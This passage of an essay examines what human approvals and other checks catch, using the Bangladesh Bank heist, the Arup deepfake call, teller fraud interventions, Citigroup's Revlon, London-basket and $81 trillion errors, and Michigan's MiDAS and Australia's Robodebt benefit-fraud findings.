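| $850m, second attempt | The Fed held 30 orders for sanctions review, then judged them suspicious | Sanctions screening and luck led to the review; people recognised possible fraud |
| $20m, paid | An intermediary bank queried a misspelt payee and the payment came back | Luck supplied the misspelling; probably a person noticed it |
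| $81m, paid | Fed staff sent queries that nobody in Dhaka saw in time | Nothing stopped it |

The misspelt payee was a supposed charity in Sri Lanka. According to Finextra's *Poor spelling thwarts Bangladesh Bank hackers*, the hackers wrote "fandation" for "foundation", and Deutsche Bank, which was routing the transfer, asked for clarification. A program that checks only format and authentication would not catch a spelling mistake. But if the hackers had spelled the name correctly, they would have got the $20 million.

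The sanctions review depended on a coincidence. The hackers were sending hundreds of millions to a bank in the Philippines whose address contained the word "Jupiter". Das and Spicer found that a tanker and a shipping firm on the US sanctions list for Iran shared that name. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the orders told Reuters it was a "total fluke" that the Fed didn't pay the full amount.

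Accounts of the sequence differ. According to Fortune (2016), the New York Fed says it held the 30 orders for sanctions review and only afterwards considered them potentially fraudulent. Finextra's early report instead credits the Fed with noticing how many payments were going to private entities. Das and Spicer's sources say the word "Jupiter" raised the alarm only on Friday, and four of the five orders the Fed had already paid also contained the word. On any of these accounts, the sanctions check was not a reliable way to stop fraud.

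Apart from the hackers' spelling, Fed staff had other reasons for suspicion. By the end of Thursday they were worried enough about 12 of the orders to write to Bangladesh Bank, pointing out that the beneficiaries were individuals. But they sent the question over SWIFT, and the hackers had sabotaged the system in Dhaka that received and printed SWIFT messages. A Bangladesh Bank official who found no printouts on Friday morning assumed the printer had broken, as it had before, and went home. The Fed sent two more queries over SWIFT that day and didn't try another channel. The lack of a reply wasn't alarming because clients often took up to three days to respond.

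Staff in Dhaka finally printed the messages on Saturday afternoon. They emailed, phoned and faxed the Fed using contact details from its website, but the Fed monitored those channels only on weekdays. The Fed told Bangladesh Bank on Monday evening, New York time, that it had alerted the other banks. By then it was too late to stop the $81 million, which disappeared into the Philippine casino industry.

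The people who reviewed the orders recognised the right warning sign but had no working way to confirm it. A phone call to a duty officer in Dhaka on Thursday would have come after the five payments, but perhaps in time to recall them. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders, according to one of Reuters' sources. Better software would have helped at least as much, because a rule that held any first payment to an individual would have stopped the four orders that made up the $81 million before they left, and would have raised no false alarms in the preceding eight months.

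### The video call at Arup

In January 2024, a finance employee in Hong Kong at the British engineering firm Arup got an email about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the UK office. The University of Hong Kong's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024) relays the police account that the employee at first suspected phishing. A video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues then reassured the employee, who sent the scammers HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) in 15 transfers.

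Everyone else on the call was an AI-generated fake. The criminals had made the fakes from publicly available video and audio, according to the police account in Business Insider India. Arup said in a statement carried by MyJoyOnline that the criminals hadn't compromised any of its internal systems. They didn't need to, because the employee already had access to the payment system.

The call failed as a confirmation because it came from the criminals. Police told the news agency AFP that the employee "received" the conference calls (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024), so the criminals chose the channel, the time and the participants. One group controlled all the familiar faces on the call, so together they provided no more independent evidence than one would have, although they may have seemed like several witnesses. A second signatory on the same call would have added little for the same reason.

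If the employee had hung up and called the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory, even a perfect deepfake would have failed. *Arup Deepfake*, an account by the security vendor PurpleSec, says the fraud came to light when the employee contacted the real headquarters. This was effectively a call-back, but the employee had already made 15 transfers.

Training staff to look for odd lip movements is a poor substitute for a call-back, because it works only while the fakes are bad. In 2025 the FBI received 22,364 internet crime complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, though these cover every kind of internet crime, not just fake executives. An AI agent could probably make a call-back as well as a clerk could, if it used the number on file, because the protection comes from reaching somebody who knows whether the request is real.

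### What trained tellers stop

Calling a customer back to confirm a payment doesn't catch fraud when the customer has been deceived into making it. A pensioner who believes in a fake investment will confirm the payment each time the bank asks. The teller has to question the reason for the payment, and may have to persuade the customer that a trusted friend or adviser is a thief.

The best-known measurement of this comes from BankSafe, a training course that AARP, the American organisation for older people, developed for staff at banks and credit unions. The 2018 pilot involved 1,816 employees from 82 institutions in 11 states. Researchers at Virginia Tech compared employees who took the course with a control group over the following six months. The trained group stopped roughly $900,000 from leaving older customers' accounts, while the control group stopped $54,384. Per employee, the trained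 group saved 12 times as much money, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019). Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* found that trained staff also reported suspected exploitation at four times the control group's rate.

The 12-fold figure is uncertain. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* lists, among the results, one customer who avoided losing $500,000. If the total includes that customer, one case accounts for more than half of it, and without it the trained staff saved about five times as much per employee as the untrained staff. That is still a large difference, but part of it may be better reporting, since a course on exploitation teaches people to recognise and record it. If institutions chose who took the course, the trained group may also have included the more motivated staff. Nobody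 counted the frauds that either group missed, so the study doesn't give a catch rate.

BankSafe also provides only limited evidence about the effect of removing tellers, because both groups had them. The training saved between $500 and $900 per trained employee in six months, depending on whether the 1,816 employees include the control group. That easily justifies a short online course for staff who are already at the counter, but it is far less than a teller's wage, so a bank closes a branch for other reasons and loses this protection as a side effect.

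Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, British branch staff learn the signs that a criminal may be directing a customer, and when they see them they call the police, who come to the branch. This is a stronger power than the American staff in the BankSafe figures needed. UK Finance credits the scheme with stopping £58.8 million of losses in 2025 from 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 a call. Police made 136 arrests.

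One of those calls, in April 2025, concerned two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering and returned to the branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. Staff called the police, who arrested both roofers. Payment software would have had little evidence of fraud, since the customers were genuine and wanted to pay, and the money was going to the company they intended.

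Customers lost £35.8 million in 2025 through authorised payments they made in branches. The scheme stopped £58.8 million, which suggests that branch staff catch about 62% of the money at risk. This rough figure is probably too high. Some of the customers whom staff stopped would have changed their minds anyway, and some may have paid the criminal later from a phone. The losses also leave out frauds that victims haven't discovered, and the £58.8 million may include cash withdrawals, which the £35.8 million doesn't. Still, the conversations at the counter would look worthwhile even if the true rate were well below 62%.

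The larger problem is that few fraudulent payments go through a teller. Branches handled 1% of authorised fraud payments in 2025, down from almost 4% in 2020, while mobile banking handled 79%. Branch payments are much larger on average, so they still made up 6% of the losses. Branch checks may matter less each year even if tellers catch the same share of the fraud they see. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* noted that efforts to extend the Banking Protocol beyond branches appeared to have stalled.

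### Payee-name checks, holds and warnings

British banks have tried to build parts of the teller's job into their apps. The most widespread of these checks is Confirmation of Payee, which compares the name the payer types with the name on the receiving account. If the clerk enters the chair supplier's name and the account belongs to somebody else, the app shows a mismatch before the payment is sent. The largest banks began introducing it in 2019, and it now covers about 99% of transfers over Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant payment system.

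Checking the payee's name against the account is the part of this work that software does best, and it is more consistent than a clerk who may or may not notice a changed account number. The loss figures are consistent with this. Invoice redirection, where the payer means to pay a real supplier, cost customers of UK Finance's members £68.8 million in 2020 and £41.3 million in 2025. Losses from criminals posing as chief executives halved in 2025 to £5.6 million. But losses from scams in which the payer correctly identifies the payee, and the payee is a crook, rose by 35% in a year to £437 million. A name check can't stop those scams. It would have passed the roofers, and probably also the $81 million from Bangladesh Bank, because those orders named the individuals who held the accounts.

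The contrast is only suggestive. Banks also added warnings and ran publicity campaigns over the same years, and criminals may have moved to investment and romance scams because name checks made redirection harder. Invoice redirection still happens. Payers can click past a mismatch, especially if the criminal has told them to expect the name of a parent company or a new trading name.

A hold delays a payment, much as queuing at a bank counter does. Since October 2024, British law has given banks longer to delay a payment when they suspect fraud. The delay only helps if somebody uses it to find out more about the payment, because a customer who believes the criminal will usually still believe them a few days later. On-screen warnings can include the question a teller would ask, but not the follow-up. A criminal can tell the victim in advance which box to tick, and frequent warnings on harmless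 payments cause approval fatigue. UK Finance concedes that investment scam victims who trust the payee are likely to go ahead despite warnings.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK payments regulator, is the newest evidence on these measures together. It mainly evaluates a rule that since October 2024 has made banks reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. In the rule's first year, losses from these scams over Faster Payments were about 21%, or £73 million a year, lower than in 2023. UK Finance's 19% rise doesn't contradict this, because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counts it when it happens. Many of the investment scams in cases closed in 2025 began before the rule took effect.

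That also means victims had yet to report some of the scams from the first year, so the real fall may be smaller. The rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no control group. Losses fell most at the banks that had the highest fraud rates before the rule. Frontier Economics takes this as a sign that the rule worked, but unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rule didn't cover. Losses on international transfers, for example, rose by 40% in 2025.

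We can learn more about tellers from what banks did once they had to bear the losses. Of the 23 payment firms that supplied data, 20 reported more automated monitoring of outgoing payments, about 15 changed their warnings and eight introduced holds. But around 12 also increased their direct contact with customers, and some created or expanded specialist teams for it. Frontier Economics describes labour-intensive conversations that interrupt the scam and help customers reconsider, which people in the industry call "breaking the spell". One bank said it runs 33 AI models that pick out payments for its staff to discuss with customers.

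These banks use software to identify suspicious payments and staff to talk to the customer once a payment has been stopped. A teller could check only the payments of the few customers at the counter. The evaluation can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of the monitoring. But the banks chose to pay for both when they had to cover the losses themselves, and talking to a customer about one suspicious payment is much closer to the work Bainbridge thought people were good at than approving hundreds of ordinary ones.

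## Three Citigroup errors that passed several approvals

Citigroup's staff let through three enormous errors between 2020 and 2024. Nobody was trying to deceive them, so these cases are a simpler test of what approvals catch than fraud cases, where a criminal can choose the forgery, the story and the timing. Court findings, regulators' notices and a leaked internal account also describe what the people involved were looking at, in one case almost minute by minute.

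### Three people with one mistaken belief

Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, a few lenders were swapping their shares of the loan for shares in a newer loan, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far, about $8 million. The principal, about $894 million, wasn't due for another three years.

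Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no straightforward way to do this. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the easiest way, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, which triggered the interest payments. Flexcube sent payments out by wire by default, so the operator then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", an internal Citibank account. This required entering the wash account in three fields, labelled "front", "fund" and "principal", but the operator filled in only "principal".

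Citibank required three people to approve such a transaction, a procedure it called "six-eye". The maker, who worked for the Indian contractor Wipro, entered the payment. The checker, a Wipro team manager, reviewed it. The approver, a senior Citibank manager in Delaware, gave the final sign-off.

The operator, checker and approver all believed that the "principal" field was enough, although the software manual listed all three fields. So the checker saw the right account in what seemed to be the right place, and emailed the approver that the principal was going to the wash account. The approver agreed. Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but without an amount. The same warning would have appeared if the operator had filled in everything correctly, because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

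As with Bendor's brake circuits, extra approvers multiply the protection only if they fail independently. When an error follows from a belief all three approvers share, they all miss it every time, however careful they are. The second and third signatures may still have been useful against other mistakes, such as a mistyped interest rate, so the six-eye procedure could have had a good record for years without protecting against this error.

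A check that used different information would have been more independent. Revlon had sent Citibank enough to cover the interest, and Citibank was about to pay out more than 100 times that amount. A reviewer could have compared the two amounts without knowing anything about Flexcube's fields.

Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, according to the law firm Choate (2022), but others refused to return more than $500 million. They had a strong motive to refuse, because Revlon was widely thought to be insolvent and they had just been paid in full for shares in a loan that were trading at 20% to 30% of face value.

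In February 2021 a district court let those lenders keep the money, under a New York rule that sometimes protects a creditor who receives a mistaken payment of a genuine debt. The appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, because the lenders had notice of the mistake and weren't yet entitled to repayment. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that all ten remaining lenders settled that December and agreed to return the money, which ended more than two years of litigation over a transfer that three people had approved.

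### The 711 warnings in London

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value of the basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

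The trader checked the value in only one field on the screen, and that field was wrong. It normally multiplied the number of units by the index price, but the price feed was down that morning and the price had defaulted to −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, the UK's financial markets regulator.

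A pop-up then listed 711 warnings across about 40 screens, with 18 visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisory arm, counts 65 hard blocks among them, which stop an order whatever the trader does. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader can dismiss. The pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without scrolling down.

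The most useful warning, which appeared because the basket exceeded $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. Instead of the basket's total value (the "wave notional"), it displayed "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". Even a trader who read all 711 lines would not have found the $444 billion figure there.

Traders had reason to expect these warnings to be harmless. In November 2020, another order from the same business went wrong after a trader closed a warning pop-up. The trader explained that it appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. Three months earlier, internal auditors had found that nobody was checking whether overrides of soft warnings in the London order system were appropriate. If Citigroup had logged how quickly traders dismissed long lists of warnings, it could have discovered that they weren't reading them long before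 anybody lost money.

After the hard blocks removed some of the orders, the trader got a second pop-up, titled "Final Trade Confirmation". It showed the number of remaining orders, 291, and their total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", although the total value was correct, easy to see and more than 3,000 times what the trader intended.

That click suggests that replacing a bad warning with a clearer one may not be enough. The confirmation came right after the long list, and it went to the person who had made the mistake and had just seen a number that seemed reassuring. If it appeared on every order, as its name suggests, that person probably clicked "OK" out of habit, as programmers can when they approve a coding agent's commands all day.

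| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | $444bn |
| Trader dismisses the soft warnings | $0 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks on single stocks, at $2bn or 200m shares | $248bn | $196bn |
| Trader confirms the total | $0 | $196bn |
| Trading system rejects orders with missing data or closed markets | $7bn | $189bn |
| Four automatic controls suspend orders during trading | $163bn | about $25bn |
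| Trader cancels after 14 minutes | Almost all the rest | $1.4bn sold |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket, and the two confirmations stopped none of it. The trading algorithm also helped by accident, because it was designed to split a large order into small pieces and sell them over the rest of the day, presumably to avoid moving the price much. Without that delay, far more of the shares might have been sold before anybody noticed.

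Two teams were supposed to monitor the trades. One was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Its members were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and phoning trading desks and reading newswires to find the cause, which they could have found in their own monitoring tool. The other team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

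At 09:07, 11 minutes after placing the order, the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's side of the trade. The trader expected the desk to have a positive position of $1.075 billion, but it was negative by $800 million and the gap was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10.

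By then a major European share index had briefly fallen by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The two regulators fined it £27.8 million and £33.9 million, after a 30% discount for settling.

### The $81 trillion credit

The third error began in March 2024, when a sanctions filter held four payments totalling $280 on their way to a customer's account in Brazil. Citigroup soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in the system. According to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025), a syndicated Financial Times report, the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee didn't, and in April Citigroup credited the customer's account with $81 trillion.

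A second employee had checked the transaction before it was processed and missed the error too. The Financial Times doesn't describe what that person saw, so it's hard to know whether the full amount was on the screen. But both were dealing with an unfamiliar form and a payment the bank had already investigated and cleared, and neither had much reason to expect a problem.

A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit posted. The employee didn't need to know about the backup screen or the four payments to spot it. The $81 trillion error was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets, so it stood out far more in the bank's balances than in a form full of zeros.

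Citigroup was able to reverse the credit several hours later because the entry had moved money only between two of its own ledger accounts. It told reporters that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving the bank. Revlon's lenders, by contrast, already had Citibank's cash in their accounts when it asked them to return the money.

A similar mistake occurred the same month in the bank's wealth-management business. An employee pasted an account number into the dollar-amount field and almost moved about $6 billion to a customer, according to *Citi's wealth unit reports $6B near miss* (Gillespie, 2025). Someone caught the error on the next business day.

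An internal report seen by the Financial Times counted 13 near misses of at least $1 billion in 2023 and ten in 2024, a drop small enough to be chance. In a near miss, the bank processed the wrong amount but could recover the money. These 23 errors got past any checks that came before processing, but there is no count of the errors those checks stopped, so nobody can calculate a catch rate. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, which makes comparison difficult, although several former regulators and bank risk managers told the newspaper that near misses above $1 billion were unusual.

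### Looking at the result instead of the entry

| | Revlon | London basket | $81 trillion credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information before approval | The right account in one of three necessary fields | A misleading value, then a correct total | A manual entry on an unfamiliar screen |
| Independence | Three people with the same belief | One person confirming their own order | A second person checking the first one's entry |
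| Form of warning | Money will leave the bank, with no amount | 711 lines, dismissed with one click | None reported |
| What exposed the error | Discovered the next day | The desk's position in a separate risk system | The bank's account balances |
| Chance to reverse it | Needed the lenders' consent or a court | Could cancel unsold shares, but not completed sales | Could reverse an internal entry |

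In the London and $81 trillion cases, the person who noticed the error was looking at its result. Nobody had asked them to approve the transaction, and the figure they saw came from a different system or a different part of the process. This made them more independent than a second person reading the same form.

Knowing roughly what the figure should be probably also mattered. The London trader expected a position of about $1 billion and saw one with the wrong sign. The team covering the alerts had no such expectation, because it normally monitored orders from outside clients, not from the bank's own desks. A stream of large trades on an unfamiliar desk could have looked normal for that desk.

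The same approach would have suited the Revlon payment. The final approver could have checked a single line giving the total about to leave the bank and the amount received from Revlon, instead of reading the fields. A correct total doesn't always stop an error, as when the trader clicked on $196 billion. But the Revlon approver had not just made and checked the entry, would have been seeing the figure for the first time, and could have compared it with $8 million. The same three people would still have approved the payment if they had only reread the entry more carefully.

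Checking after posting often takes less work than approving each entry, because a single balance check covers many transactions. Its value depends on how much can still be reversed. The $81 trillion credit was caught after 90 minutes, which was soon enough to reverse it. In London, the sale was costing money from the first minute, and waiting for the monitoring team's email would have allowed perhaps another $1 billion of sales. For Revlon, even a check the same evening might have been too late, because the wires had already gone out and the lenders had little incentive to return the money.

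If the company buying chairs records $90,000 in its own books instead of $9,000, the error can safely wait until somebody reconciles them. Once it has paid the supplier $90,000, getting the excess back depends on the supplier's honesty and solvency. It therefore makes sense to move checks on internal entries to after posting, but to keep checking large payments to outsiders before the money leaves.

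### Would a simple automatic limit have been enough?

An automatic limit on order value would have prevented the London error without a better human check. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but nobody had extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the whole order. Citigroup added one 11 days after the incident and cut the limit on a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

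The soft warning about the London basket's total fired without a value, so a hard limit that relied on the same missing data would have stopped the order only if it blocked orders by default when data was missing. A $4 billion limit also stops only very large errors. It would have let through a basket 50 times the intended size, worth $2.9 billion. According to the FCA, a hard limit based on each stock's normal trading volume would also have stopped the $444 billion basket. Citigroup applied that limit to some kinds of order but not to this one.

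The reply also holds for the $81 trillion credit, since almost any limit on the entry screen would have rejected it. But that would mainly have saved the bank several hours of work and some embarrassment. Gulf News' *Citi accidentally credits client account with $81 trillion* quotes Citigroup as saying that a payment of that size "could not actually have been executed". The $6 billion error is harder to catch with a limit, because a large bank does make genuine payments of that size. A useful limit would have to reflect what is normal for the customer or business. FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error* reports that Citigroup has since introduced a companywide tool to vet large, anomalous payments.

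For Revlon, a limit on the amount entered would have blocked the correct transaction too, because the correct procedure also required staff to enter a full repayment of $894 million. A limit on money leaving the bank would have been better, but a bank that administers billion-dollar loans must sometimes send lenders that much. A more suitable rule would hold any payment to lenders that exceeds what the borrower has sent. Software can easily apply this rule, much as it matches an invoice with an order, but somebody has to think of it and connect the records of payments to lenders with those of money received from the borrower.

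Limits also need people to maintain them. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup's London staff raised the threshold for suspending trading in a stock from a 5% price move to 15%. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the 2022 error, during which the control suspended only eight orders. In a separate system that quoted prices to clients, traders changed a maximum-size limit about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that bank policy required, which they didn't know they needed. Thirty-one of those changes were increases. Human approval is probably more useful for changes like these than for each trade, because a reviewer who sees a few consequential changes has time to ask why somebody wants them.

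Removing an automatic check can be risky even when the check is redundant. In January 2021, Citigroup's equities business asked its technology team to switch off some risk checks in one trading system because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, the change also switched off the control against duplicate orders and checks on volume and price. The monitoring teams didn't notice, because a control that is off sends no alerts. That May, the trading system began generating about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The stock exchange spotted the problem, and the system had produced more than a million orders by the time staff stopped it.

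## Benefit fraud findings made without caseworkers in Michigan and Australia

Citigroup had its own money at risk and discovered each of its three errors by the next day. A government agency that wrongly accuses somebody of benefit fraud has less reason to notice its mistake, because the accused person bears the loss, the agency collects a penalty, and rising collections can look like success. In the 2010s, Michigan and Australia both let software raise such claims against people, and both later had to cancel many of them. Michigan also published separate results for cases in which staff had taken part, and these come about as close as any evidence to measuring what a caseworker adds.

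### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had drawn unemployment benefits they weren't entitled to. The fullest account of how it worked is *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five accused claimants.

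MiDAS flagged a claimant when records disagreed, for example when an employer reported wages for a period in which the person had drawn benefits. Benefits depended on weekly earnings, but employers often reported only a quarterly total. The agency used income averaging, which spread that total evenly over the 13 weeks. If somebody drew benefits for six weeks, then found a job and earned $7,000 in the other seven, averaging assigned them earnings of about $538 in every week, including the six in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing.

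One plaintiff's notice listed wages of exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks. MiDAS calculated an overpayment of $362 a week, or $4,706, and added a penalty of $18,824, four times as much. (She later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't prove that she was innocent.)

After flagging a claimant, MiDAS sent a questionnaire by post or to an online account. The claimant had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If the claimant didn't answer, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also wrote that any mistake was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which the software had no way of assessing.

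Not answering the questionnaire was weak evidence of fraud. Many of these people no longer drew benefits, so they had little reason to check their agency accounts, and others had moved. The new questionnaire, unlike the old one, didn't warn them that failing to answer would lead to a fraud finding.

The penalty was between two and four times the overpayment. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, MiDAS sent a demand for the money and then intercepted their tax refunds. The agency could also take part of their wages. According to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017), the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years.

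Before MiDAS, the questionnaires set out the evidence against the claimant and left room for handwritten answers, which an employee had to read. CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, complained that staff were reluctant to find fraud because they considered the consequences too punitive, and urged the agency to change that culture. The reluctance was probably useful, because it made staff want good evidence before they multiplied somebody's debt by five. But it also had a drawback. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* reports that state auditors found the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had gone more than three years without collecting fraud penalties.

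CSG suggested that MiDAS should recommend a decision for an examiner to review, and that a manager should have to approve any decision that departed from the recommendation. Examiners would probably have tended to agree with the computer, because disagreeing would have taken longer. The agency went further and let MiDAS issue findings by itself, usually at night.

### The state's own review

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later, it finished re-examining 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) divides these into findings that the computer resolved alone and findings that the computer started and then referred to an investigator.

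| | Computer alone | Staff took part |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Number reversed (approximate) | 34,200 | 9,900 |
| Number upheld (approximate) | 6,000 | 12,600 |

In most reversals, the agency concluded that the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so the claimant could still owe money. But the original fraud finding was a serious error, because the penalty depended on intent.

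Accounts of MiDAS more often quote an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases, of which 20,965 turned out not to be fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer had decided all of these cases alone, so the 93% does not describe the whole system. The final review covered almost 18,000 more computer-only findings. If the early batch is part of the final total, the agency reversed about three in four of the additional cases, which lowered the combined rate to 85%.

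The additional cases may have been stronger, or the agency may have changed how it sorted them. In February 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency welcomes opportunity to work with Legislature in continuing efforts* (2017) reported about 22,000 computer-only cases and 28,000 with some staff involvement. By August, the computer-only group had nearly doubled and the other had shrunk by more than 5,000. It is therefore a bit uncertain which cases belong in which group, but moving a few thousand between them wouldn't close a gap of 41 percentage points.

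### Did the staff make the difference?

The gap is only partly evidence about the staff, because nobody assigned cases to them at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff's cases as also involving contact with the claimant. Claimants who answered might have admitted to working, which would be solid evidence regardless of who reviewed it. The computer's cases, however, included people who never replied. Such admissions would have made findings with staff involvement hold up better even if the staff had approved everything. But the agency may instead have sent its staff the hardest cases, and then the gap would understate what they added.

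The review also included only findings of fraud, so its figures can't establish how well employees caught false flags. If an employee dismissed a flag, the claimant received no penalty and the case isn't among the 22,589. Employees might have received the same mix of flags as the computer, with 85 false flags in every 100. If they confirmed all 15 real frauds and 44% of their findings were wrong, they must have confirmed about 12 false flags and dismissed the other 73, or 86% of the false flags. But if only 44% of the flags they received were false, they could have confirmed every flag and had the same reversal rate.

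The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) reported on 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement, of which the agency had reversed 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, or 34% of the cases reviewed, the original finding relied on averaged quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. The other reversals, about 13% of the cases reviewed, were mostly for reasons specific to a case. The agency had reached the claimant and learned something new, a document had arrived after the decision, or there had been no overpayment.

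Some of the people in the 34% may actually have concealed wages, because the agency reversed an averaged finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Even so, most of the errors that got past the staff came from a rule, not from staff misreading something.

### Applying a faulty rule by hand

The staff had little chance of stopping those errors because they used the same rules as the computer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan found that employees made fraud findings from the same "logic trees", or fixed sequences of questions, that MiDAS used. The contractors argued that the automated findings couldn't have injured most of the plaintiffs, because people had decided their cases. The court replied that the logic trees compelled the result whether a person or MiDAS applied them.

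In one of those cases, the file names an employee beside every stage except one. The agency had sent the questionnaire to an address that the claimant said she had already left, and a later notice was returned as undeliverable. In December 2014 she phoned the agency with a new address. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and in January it found that she had committed fraud. An employee with discretion could have considered the returned notice and the phone call, but the logic tree only checked whether she had answered.

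"Staff involvement" could also be minimal. For another plaintiff, an employee typed two-year-old handwritten answers into MiDAS and opened the cases, and the software had closed them all about four hours later. In another case, a human examiner made the finding but left no reasoning. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes a bankruptcy judge who could find no evidence of who the examiner was, whether they had considered the claimant's answers or what standard of proof they had applied.

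A reviewer who has to follow a faulty rule can still catch mistakes in the facts that go into it, such as a mistyped wage, a misfiled reply or an overpayment that never happened, but can't correct errors caused by the rule itself, however carefully they work. An employee may well realise that nobody earns exactly $733.45 for 13 weeks running, but this only helps the claimant if the employee is allowed to ask the employer for weekly figures, or to refuse to make the finding without them. The second check isn't independent for errors that come from the rule. Michigan's staff had to act on a mistaken assumption whether or not they believed it, unlike Citigroup's three approvers, who shared a mistaken belief about the Revlon payment.

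Staff did help to end the automatic findings, though not by reviewing cases. According to a later ruling in the same lawsuit, also called *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the agency's director ordered the feature off after employees warned that the system was finding fraud too often. People who see hundreds of default findings have some idea of how common fraud is, so they can notice an excess even when each finding looks reasonable on its own. Ending the automatic findings still took 22 months. The lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit testified to having advised earlier against the logic trees for fraud, but the advice had no effect.

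In WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*, Silfven, speaking for the agency, says that nothing was wrong with the system, that employers had supplied inaccurate information and that federal deadlines meant the agency couldn't wait forever to decide. A caseworker would also have had to decide cases with payslips missing. But the agency could have met the deadlines without finding fraud, by recording an ordinary overpayment or no finding when the claimant stayed silent.

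### What Australian officers did before Robodebt

Australia also averaged wages, but over periods of up to a year and for far more people. Its income support depends on what a recipient earns each fortnight, while the tax office holds employers' figures for longer periods. The Department of Human Services had compared the two sets of earnings figures for years. Glenn (2017), the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, reports in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that the comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, of which officers investigated roughly the riskiest 20,000.

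barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes the 2023 report of the public inquiry into Robodebt, the scheme that replaced this process. According to the report, an officer first checked the file, then contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Only then might the department claim a debt.

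| Task | With officers | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 of the riskiest a year | 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Contacting the recipient | An officer | An automatic letter |
| Finding out fortnightly pay | An officer could require it from the employer | The recipient had to find payslips |
| Missing pay records | Averaging in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic averaging |

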